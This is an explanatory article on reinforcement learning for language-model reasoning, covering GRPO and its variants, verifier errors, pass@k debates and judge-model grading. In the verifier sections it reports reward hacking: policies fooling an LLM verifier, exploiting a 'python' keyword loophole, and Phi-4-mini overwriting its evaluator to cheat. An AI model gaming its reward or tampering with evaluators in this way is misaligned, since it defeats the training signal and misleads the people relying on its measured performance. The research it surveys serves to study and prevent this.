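# Reward Design and Hybrid Off-Policy Methods in Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Reasoning

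## How does reinforcement learning turn a score into a better reasoning model?

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by giving each of its attempts at a task a numerical score and making high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers now use them widely to teach language models to reason, which means working through a mathematics problem, a program or a medical question in many written steps before giving an answer. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the better ones. The result depends on what produces the score and on whether the model trains only on its own solutions or also on solutions from elsewhere, such as a stronger model.

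### Policies, trajectories and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. In reinforcement learning, the model is the *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each next token based on the prompt and everything written so far. A *trajectory* is the sequence of tokens that makes up one complete solution. A *rollout* is a trajectory that the policy itself produces during training. The *reward* is the trajectory's score.

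The main alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given solutions token by token. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) write both methods as the same update, which moves the model's parameters in the direction that makes each token of a solution more probable, multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT the coefficient is 1 for every token. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a simple intermediate method, has the model write its own solutions and uses a coefficient of 1 for the correct ones and 0 for the rest. Full reinforcement learning also allows negative coefficients, which make a bad solution less probable.

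Solutions used for training are *on-policy* if they come from the current policy or a very recent version of it, and *off-policy* if they come from another source, such as an older version or a stronger model. A solution by a stronger model or a person is called an *expert trajectory*. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared two versions of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. One used correct solutions from the initial model, and the other used fresh ones from the model as it changed. They performed about equally early on, when the changing model still resembled the initial one, but the version with fresh solutions did clearly better later.

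Rewards for reasoning come in four main families. An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer or program passes a check by a *verifier*, a program or model that tests a definite condition. A *Likert reward* is a single overall grade, for example from 1 to 10, that a *judge* (a language model that assesses quality) gives a solution. The training code then rescales this grade. A *rubric reward* adds up a solution's marks on a list of weighted criteria, usually specific to the prompt. A *critique* is written feedback that the model can use to revise a solution. Because a critique is text, it needs a further step before it can change the model's parameters.

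### The GRPO objective

Much of the recent work on reasoning uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeek team introduced in the same paper, or a close variant. GRPO is based on an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward a partly written solution will earn. PPO measures a solution against that prediction. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to make accurate predictions at every token although the reward usually arrives only at the end. GRPO saves memory by removing the value model and comparing each rollout with the average reward of several rollouts of the same prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt, because each rollout is judged only against the others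 in its group.

Suppose the policy writes a group of G rollouts for one prompt. Rollout i has Lᵢ tokens and earns reward Rᵢ. GRPO adjusts the parameters to increase

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ { min[ rᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ] − β KLᵢₜ }

where the first sum runs over the rollouts and the second over the tokens of each rollout.

Aᵢ is the *advantage*, which says how much better the rollout scored than its group:

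Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The sign of the advantage determines whether an update makes a token more or less likely, and its magnitude determines the size of the update. With an outcome reward, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a good step in a solution with a wrong final answer becomes less likely along with the rest of that solution.

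The *importance ratio* rᵢₜ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The ratio is exactly 1 at the first update on a batch of rollouts. Training code often makes several updates from the same batch, and the ratio matters for the later ones because the current policy then differs from the one that produced the rollouts. The DeepSeekMath team made only one update per batch, so the ratio stayed at 1. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong made sixteen updates per batch.

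Clipping keeps those repeated updates from changing token probabilities too much. The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the objective uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped products. With ε = 0.2, a common default, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has grown by 20%, because further growth no longer increases the objective. With a negative advantage, the same happens after a fall of 20%. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the objective uses the unclipped product, so the update can still correct it.

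This limit is proportional to a token's previous probability, so it restricts unlikely tokens most. DAPO gives the example of a token with probability 0.01, which can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops it. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. The policy can therefore reinforce tokens it already favors much faster than it can make unlikely ones common.

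The last term is optional. It penalises the policy's distance from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty (0.04 in the DeepSeekMath run). Many later studies set β to zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the penalty keeps the policy in the region where a learned reward model is accurate, but that a rule comparing final answers is accurate whatever the policy produces and so doesn't need the penalty. This argument seems sound for outcome rewards. It does not automatically apply to a judge's grades, because a policy that drifts far enough may find ways to raise the measured reward without the improvement that the reward stands for, which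 is called *reward hacking*.

DeepSeekMath used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model, sampling 64 rollouts per question and scoring them with a learned reward model. This training raised the model's accuracy from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model had already seen the training questions during SFT.

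### One group of eight

Take one problem, eight rollouts, and an outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Three rollouts are correct, so the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375. For right-or-wrong rewards with k correct out of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which gives √15/8 ≈ 0.484. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. The three positive advantages exactly offset the five negative ones, as they must in any group. (The DAPO team scored answers +1 and −1. That doubles both the differences and the standard deviation, so the advantages come out the same.)

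Liu and colleagues argue that two of GRPO's divisions distort training, and their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both. Without the standard deviation, the advantages in the example are simply +0.625 and −0.375. Set beside other possible groups of eight, the effect of the division is easier to see:

| Correct rollouts | Standard deviation | GRPO advantage: correct / wrong | Dr. GRPO advantage: correct / wrong |
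| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 8 | 0.331 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 |
| 3 of 8 | 0.484 | +1.29 / −0.77 | +0.625 / −0.375 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.500 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.500 / −0.500 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.331 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.125 / −0.875 |

Dividing by a small standard deviation inflates the advantages in lopsided groups. Liu and colleagues call the resulting extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a difficulty bias. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) goes further and says GRPO gives the most weight to nearly unanimous prompts, at the expense of more evenly split ones. That is true of the advantage of the one odd rollout in a group, but not of the prompt's total effect. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that at the first update, with right-or-wrong rewards, a prompt's total contribution equals the standard deviation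 times the difference between the average direction of the correct rollouts and that of the wrong ones. Under Dr. GRPO the multiplier is the standard deviation squared. For the same difference in direction, an evenly split group therefore contributes most under either method, and a group with one correct rollout in eight contributes 66% as much under GRPO and 44% as much under Dr. GRPO.

It is unclear whether the extra weight does harm, although it is called a "bias". Bay and Yearick simulated GRPO and Dr. GRPO on 6,000 prompts, with difficulties taken from a real collection of mathematics problems. After the same number of steps, the mean success rate on the prompts that started in the hardest quarter was 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. But each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so learning on one could not affect another. A language model shares its parameters across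 all prompts, so we cannot tell from the simulation which weighting would work better for it.

Dr. GRPO also removes the division by length, 1/Lᵢ. Suppose two of the five wrong rollouts run to 200 and 2,000 tokens. Both have an advantage of −0.77, but after the division each token of the long one receives a tenth of the penalty. The division therefore favours long answers among the wrong ones and short answers among the correct ones. Dr. GRPO instead divides by the same constant for every rollout, such as the maximum length. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. Under GRPO the solutions kept getting longer even when the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter, with no loss of accuracy. Some of the growth in length therefore comes from how the loss is calculated, although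 it was popularly read as evidence of deepening thought. Liu and colleagues also found the length division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's own formula doesn't include it.

### When every rollout gets the same reward

Now let all eight rollouts be wrong. The mean is 0, each reward minus the mean is 0, and so is every advantage. Dr. GRPO gives zero directly. GRPO's formula gives zero divided by zero, which implementations avoid by adding a small constant to the standard deviation, and the result is again zero. If all eight are correct, the mean is 1 and the differences vanish in the same way. In both cases the prompt contributes no gradient, meaning that it gives the update no direction at all. (A KL penalty, if present, still acts, but it only pulls the policy back toward the reference model.)

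A group of eight correct answers wastes computation but does little other harm, since the policy can already solve the problem. A group of eight wrong answers is worse, because the policy still needs to improve on that problem and the algorithm has no successful example to learn from. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, all eight rollouts fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. This is 43% at p = 10%. At p = 1% it is 92%, so the problem yields a usable group on only about one visit in thirteen, and at p = 0 no number of rollouts helps.

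Such groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick used the success rates of the open model Llama-3.1-8B on 215,608 problems from the Big-Math collection to calculate that 44% of groups of eight attempts would be all correct or all incorrect. For groups of 64, the figure would still be 17%. Llama had failed all 64 recorded attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on another 7.2%.

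In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with on-policy reinforcement learning on an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems. The reward rose on the easier set but collapsed to zero on the harder one, because the policy almost never produced a correct solution to reinforce.

One widely used remedy, DAPO's *dynamic sampling*, discards unanimous groups and draws new prompts until the batch is full of mixed ones. This makes training faster and steadier. It was the last of several cumulative changes to the training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it raised the score on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 42% to 50%. But the discarded groups include the problems the policy can't yet solve, and the policy can't learn from those until training on other problems has improved it enough to solve them sometimes. Getting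 a signal from them sooner requires either a reward that distinguishes between wrong answers or a correct solution from another source added to the group.

Groups can also become unanimous because the rollouts stop differing. This is related to the policy's *entropy*, which measures how spread out its next-token probabilities are. At one position, entropy is −Σ p log p over the vocabulary (with natural logarithms), which is zero if a single token has all the probability and about 2.3 if ten tokens share it equally. Low entropy means little exploration. GRPO tends to lower entropy because it keeps moving probability toward whatever has already worked. In the on-policy runs of Yan and colleagues, entropy fell to nearly zero within about 200 steps, and the DAPO team saw some groups whose rollouts were almost identical.

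Clipping contributes to this by limiting how much the probability of unlikely tokens can rise, so the DAPO team raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8. Entropy stayed higher, and the AIME score rose from 36% to 38%. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that DAPO slowed the fall in entropy on the MATH problems, but entropy still declined clearly on the easier GSM8K problems.

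### Benchmarks and measures

Studies of these methods draw on a fairly small stock of tests. Five are mathematics sets, whose contents *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes:

| Benchmark | Problems | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024, AIME 2025 | 30 each | American Invitational Mathematics Examination; integer answers |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | American high-school competition problems that need no calculus |
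| MATH-500 | 500 | A selection from the test part of MATH, itself 12,500 high-school competition problems |
| Minerva | 272 | Undergraduate science and mathematics problems from MIT's open course materials |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | The English, text-only mathematics problems from a larger set of 8,476 in mathematics and physics |

Three other benchmarks test whether a gain extends beyond mathematics. GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the questions were selected because two independent experts answered each one correctly and most skilled non-experts got it wrong, even with web access. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) is a broad test of academic subjects with ten options per question, so guessing scores about 10%. HealthBench has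 no answer key. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it consists of 5,000 health conversations, developed with 262 physicians, and is scored with rubrics that physicians wrote. This makes it the natural test for rubric rewards, but it also closely resembles the training signal.

Two recurring measures are *avg@k*, the mean accuracy over k samples per problem, and *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary single-attempt accuracy. Avg@k and pass@k can differ widely. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, its expected avg@32 is 5%, but its pass@32 is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. Avg@32 is the usual choice for AIME because single runs are noisy. One problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) shows that single runs of the same model can range from 30% to 70%. Pass@k is closer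 to a measure of whether a model can solve a problem at all. Liu and colleagues use pass@8 to judge whether a model is ready for reinforcement learning, because a model that never samples a correct solution gives the algorithm nothing to reinforce.

Most of these experiments train open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so their scores can be used to compare training methods but do not show what the strongest current models can do.

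Whether reinforcement learning appears to improve a model can depend on the measure. When the DeepSeekMath team drew many samples per problem, they found that GRPO had improved the accuracy of the majority answer but had not changed pass@k. They interpreted this to mean that training had made the policy more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but had not enabled it to solve new ones. They suggested that this might be because they used only questions from the SFT stage and generated solutions by plain sampling from the policy.

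## What does checking only the final answer teach a model?

An outcome reward for mathematics needs only a problem and a reference answer. The prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer in a marked place, usually a box. The verifier extracts that answer, removes differences in spacing and formatting, and checks whether the result equals the reference. It may compare the two strings, allow a small numerical tolerance, or use algebra software to check that two expressions are equal. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier runs the program on unit tests, which pair inputs with the outputs they should produce, and the reward is normally 1 only if the program passes them all. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

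These checks are hard to exploit because they ignore almost everything the policy writes, so a confident tone can't make a wrong answer pass. A learned score responds to patterns anywhere in the text, which leaves more room for reward hacking. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based verifiers for mathematics and found that more than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B using a language model to recheck answers that the rules had rejected. One model they had fine-tuned for this task judged a fixed set of answers more accurately than its untuned version, but the policy learned to fool it. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that after about step 450 of this training run, the measured reward rose while the true quality of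 the answers fell.

### When the check is wrong

Rule-based verifiers err mainly by rejecting correct answers (*false negatives*). For example, they may treat 180 minutes and 3 hours as different answers. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the rules accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder datasets. They also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models than from weaker ones, because they often misjudge answers to complex problems that only stronger models can solve. *TinyV* (2025) lists differences in language, formatting and notation as the most common causes of false negatives. According to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected answers in that study were correct.

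A false negative can make a model less likely to produce a correct solution. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct but the verifier rejects one. That rollout should have an advantage of +1.00, but GRPO gives it −0.77 because the verifier counts only three successes. If it had been the only correct rollout, the group would have had no successes and so no gradient. To estimate the harm from false negatives, Huang and colleagues used a small, untuned language model to re-examine the rejected answers. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took about a quarter longer.

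Unit tests usually fail in the opposite direction, by accepting wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests of MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that an extended test suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong, so the extended tests also had errors. In a study of SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software, an attacker found a known-incorrect repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

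The damage depends mostly on whether the policy can learn to trigger the error. Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers with probability ρ⁺ and rejects correct ones with probability ρ⁻, at random. The expected reward is then ρ⁺ for a wrong answer and 1 − ρ⁻ for a correct one, which leaves a gap of

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

where a perfect verifier would have a gap of 1. Subtracting the group's mean removes whatever the two have in common, so only the gap drives learning. In theory, a positive J slows learning, a J of zero stops it and a negative J reverses it. Policies can tolerate a good deal of such noise. In one study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 although the researchers had flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions (J = 0.2), against 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%, which the formula does not predict.

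A systematic false positive can be far worse. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the verifier wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python". The policy learned to write the word, and its real accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When the loophole worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. Weak MBPP tests did much less damage. They inflated the training reward by about eight points but left accuracy on held-out problems essentially unchanged, and the wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps. The policy could not turn those gaps into a general trick. But when the small model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the evaluator, it ended up cheating on 99.9% of its attempts. Outcome rewards therefore resist exploitation only if the policy can't tamper with the verifier and the verifier's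 errors don't follow a pattern that the policy can easily produce.

### Right answers without useful reasoning

Even a perfect verifier of final answers gives no credit for the reasoning that precedes them. The reasoning might improve anyway, since the model presumably needs it to get the answer right. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

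The first, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is about whether the model's answer depends on what it wrote. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability pₖ that it gives to the answer it reached with the full reasoning of T tokens. Then

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If CIR is close to zero, the model was already about as committed to its answer before it wrote the reasoning.

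The second, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), measures whether someone else could follow the reasoning to the answer. The researchers delete the answer from the text and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if that model returns the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. A vague plan such as "apply each operation in turn" scores 0, because nobody can carry it out without the question.

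Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO and an outcome reward on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a set of automatically generated puzzles. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. The declines were mostly on tasks where accuracy rose by less than 50 percentage points, and only tasks with larger gains reliably improved on both measures. On one matrix-manipulation task, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to a restatement of the instructions. On a number puzzle, a model's entire reasoning at the end of training was "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its prompt.

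This is probably because the models did not need written reasoning for these tasks. The team trained a second set of models to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models did about as well as the ones that reasoned, and slightly better on average. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned scored 18 points higher. Outcome training seems to preserve reasoning where it helps and let it decay where answering immediately works as well.

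The result on harder mathematics fits this explanation. On MATH Level 5, the most difficult part of the MATH set, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. (That gain of 45 points is a little under 50, so the threshold on the puzzles was not a general law.)

But higher scores on these measures don't mean that the reasoning is valid. In one example, the trained model has to find the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. The model instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), which also has an area of 4.5. An outcome reward gives this solution full marks. SR could too, since another model could follow the same mistaken steps to the same number.

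Yu and colleagues also found that adding either measure to the outcome reward raised both measures without lowering final accuracy. This suggests that the problem is fixable, at least on tasks of this kind, and means that accuracy alone could not have revealed it.

### New ability or better odds?

A larger dispute is about where the accuracy gains come from. Outcome training might teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might only make the model more likely to choose solutions it could already produce. DeepSeekMath found that GRPO improved the majority answer but not pass@k. This suggested the second explanation, but the evidence came from one model and two benchmarks.

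Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the case much more broadly. They compared the pass@k of models before and after outcome training in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

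Lucky guesses by the base model over many attempts can't explain the whole result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one valid solution. On AIME 2024, five of six did, leaving out one ambiguous case. The curves also crossed on coding problems, where guessing a program that passes every test is close to impossible.

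They also measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more typical solutions. This suggests that training did not produce a new kind of solution, but the test covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by *distillation*, meaning SFT on a stronger model's solutions, outperformed its base model at every k. This result is one of the main reasons for using outside solutions in training.

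A pass@k curve, however, shows only how many problems a model solves, not which ones. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares the original and trained models problem by problem, counting a problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. After long outcome training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 problems that the original model did not, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. Of the 48 new problems, 39 were outside mathematics. On some puzzles, training only made success far more frequent. The first version of ProRL solved 96% of hard graph-coloring problems on the first attempt, against 12% for the original model, but with 2,048 attempts both models solved them all.

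Wu and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, one with SFT and one with DAPO. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but with 256 attempts SFT reached 66.9% and DAPO only 55.2%, below the base model's 63.2%. The loss of coverage was therefore not inevitable with this model and dataset. But SFT received worked solutions while DAPO received only a check of the answer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

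### How pass@256 can fall while a model solves new problems

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what this implies. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and tracked 976 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench. In 256 attempts at each problem, the base model had solved 711 at least once but never the other 265. By the end of training, the model could solve 38 of those 265 but could no longer solve 152 of the 711. Its total therefore fell from 711 (73%) to 597 (61%).

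The counts from both studies show the same pattern:

| Trained model | Attempts per problem | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 (Wu and colleagues) | 1,024 or more | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B (Wu and colleagues) | 1,024 or more | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (Wu and colleagues) | 256 | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
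| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Chen and colleagues) | 256 | 559 | 38 | 152 | 227 |

Pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls because, at large k, pass@k is most sensitive to problems the policy rarely solves. A problem solved with probability p has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which increases with p at the rate k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. At k = 256, this rate is close to 256 when p is near zero and negligible once p reaches a few percent. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 20% to 60% and lowers it on another from 1% to 0.1%. Pass@256 stays at practically 100% on the first problem but drops from 92% to 23% on the second. Averaged over the two, pass@1 rises by about 20 points and pass@256 falls by about 35.

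Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary training consists mostly of updates of the first kind. With eight rollouts, a single success suggests that p is around 1/8, where pass@256 is already within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Further training on the problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it keeps concentrating the policy on solutions it already favors, which can eliminate rare correct solutions to other problems. Much of this training barely improves even pass@1. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

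This is a good argument that a falling total does not rule out new ability, but the direct evidence for new ability is weaker. Of the 38 gained problems, 21 had only one correct sample out of 256. If training had not changed a problem's true success rate, and only one of the 512 attempts made before and after training had succeeded, that success would come after training half the time. Only three of the 38 had five or more correct samples, enough to make luck an unlikely explanation for any single problem. The evidence for losses is stronger, since 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five correct samples before training. Chance alone should also produce about as many gains as losses, but losses outnumbered gains 152 to 38.

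In another experiment, the team updated the policy only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. Standard GRPO gets no gradient from such groups, so they used a loss that lowers the probability of the failed solutions. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. This supports their account of where the damage comes from, although the model could already solve some of these problems. A problem with a 5% success rate produces eight failures in a row 66% of the time, yet its pass@256 is almost 1. Their full method, which gives most weight to problems with few or no successes, matched the base model's pass@256 on OlympiadBench, exceeded it by 0.2 points on Minerva, and solved three more of the 30 AIME problems. The full method therefore mostly avoided losses, and the evidence that it added ability is weak.

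### Looking inside the model, and checking the whole solution

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes inside OLMo-2-1B during outcome training, using 13 saved versions of the model. They planted arithmetic errors in its solutions to GSM8K problems and trained simple classifiers, or *probes*, to detect the errors from the model's internal activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes for the main type of error scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, with no clear trend. A probe trained to tell early versions from late ones scored 0.93 at the final answer but near chance during the reasoning.

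This suggests that training changed how the model produced its answer more than how it represented arithmetic mistakes. It can't show much more, because the first saved version already had 200 steps of training, first-attempt accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, and a model could learn a new solution method without representing errors differently. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, but that is only three more of the 128 problems.

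Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, chose two problems where a program can check the whole solution. One is to schedule as many non-overlapping activities as possible. The other is to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers, which is the longest series of rising values left after skipping entries. Every instance had exactly one best solution. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward for the final number alone (how many activities, or how long a subsequence), then also checked which items the model had selected.

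On scheduling, the base model's pass@256 for the number was close to 100%, which means little because the number is never above 16 and is easy to guess. For the exact schedule, pass@256 rose from 14% before training to 64% after. This reverses the usual crossing, even though the reward never checked the schedule. On the subsequence task, the majority answer for the number became more accurate, but the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning and was worse than the base model at finding the subsequence. Rewarding the exact sequence instead raised the accuracy of the majority sequence from about 8% to 42%.

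Alam and Rastogi conclude that the answer-only gains on the second task came from superficial heuristics, partly because they could predict the trained model's answers from simple features of the list. This test is not decisive, because the features included quantities from patience sorting, a standard algorithm for this problem, which would also help predict the answers of a model that solved the problem properly. The drop in correct subsequences is better evidence for their conclusion.

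These case studies show that both outcomes are possible under the same reward, but with one main model and two artificial tasks, they don't show how often either occurs in ordinary mathematics. The scheduling result is also evidence against any general claim that outcome training only reorders what a base model can readily produce, since 256 attempts at the base model's success rate would rarely have found those schedules.

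## What happens when a judge model grades each answer on a scale?

Many questions have no final answer that a program can check. A patient who describes chest pain, for example, needs advice that is accurate, complete and clear, and two good replies may share hardly a sentence. The simplest way to train on such questions is to show each reply to a judge model and use its overall grade as the reward.

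### From a grade to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes training Qwen2.5-7B in this way on medical and science questions. The policy wrote 16 answers to each question. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, received the question and one answer at a time and was instructed to rate the answer's overall quality from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent), in a fixed, machine-readable format. The training code rescaled the grade to between 0 and 1 and passed it to GRPO.

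Dividing a grade of 7 by 10 rescales it to 0.7, while subtracting 1 and then dividing by 9 rescales it to 0.67. The choice makes no difference under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, canceling any shift or stretch. It matters under Dr. GRPO, which keeps the original scale, and whenever the code adds the grade to another reward, such as one for correct formatting.

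This is *direct* grading, and its quality is limited by the judge's own knowledge of the subject. In *reference-guided* grading, the judge also receives an answer written by an expert or a stronger model and grades the policy's answer against it. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two methods by training on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing on 1,000 others. The policy trained with direct grades scored 23.9%, and the one trained with reference-guided grades scored 31.7%. Rubric rewards scored higher still. SFT on the expert answers reached only 20.4%, so the references helped more when used for grading than when used as training examples.

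A weak judge probably gains most from a reference. In a separate comparison on synthetic medical data, policies trained on direct grades from three larger judges scored between 24.9% and 25.4%, while one trained on direct grades from a 7-billion-parameter judge scored 22.0%. But using references means that every prompt needs one, and the judge may mark down a good answer that takes a different approach.

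### Seven 7s and one 8

If the judge gives all eight answers a 7, the prompt contributes nothing, even if some answers are clearly better than others. The same happens when all eight solutions in a group are wrong.

Now suppose that one of the eight gets an 8. After division by ten, the mean is 0.7125 and the standard deviation is 0.033. The 8 has an advantage of (0.8 − 0.7125)/0.033 ≈ +2.65, and each 7 has −0.38. An outcome reward gives exactly these advantages when one solution in eight is correct. GRPO therefore responds to a single grade point as strongly as to the difference between solving a problem and failing it. A larger gap would change nothing, because the division cancels it:

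| Grades in the group | Standard deviation | GRPO advantage: odd one / the rest | Without the division: odd one / the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight 7s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven 7s and one 8 | 0.033 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.088 / −0.013 |
| Seven 7s and one 10 | 0.099 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.263 / −0.038 |
| Seven 7s and one 3 | 0.132 | −2.65 / +0.38 | −0.350 / +0.050 |

This is harmful when the extra point doesn't reflect a real difference. Suppose the eight answers are equally good, and the judge gives each one a 7 with probability 90% and an 8 with probability 10%. The grades will differ in 57% of such groups, and the advantages in those groups will be as large as if the differences were real. Like random verifier errors, this noise slows learning.

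*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) bounds the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, the division changes the relative weight of mixed groups by a factor of at most 1.51. With a fractional reward, such as the share of 40 people who chose a recommended item, a difference of one vote can count as much as a difference of 40. By the same reasoning, a one-point difference on a 1-to-10 scale can count as much as a nine-point difference. One run with fractional rewards diverged, but another, with a different model and a control on length, trained normally, so the bound describes a worst case.

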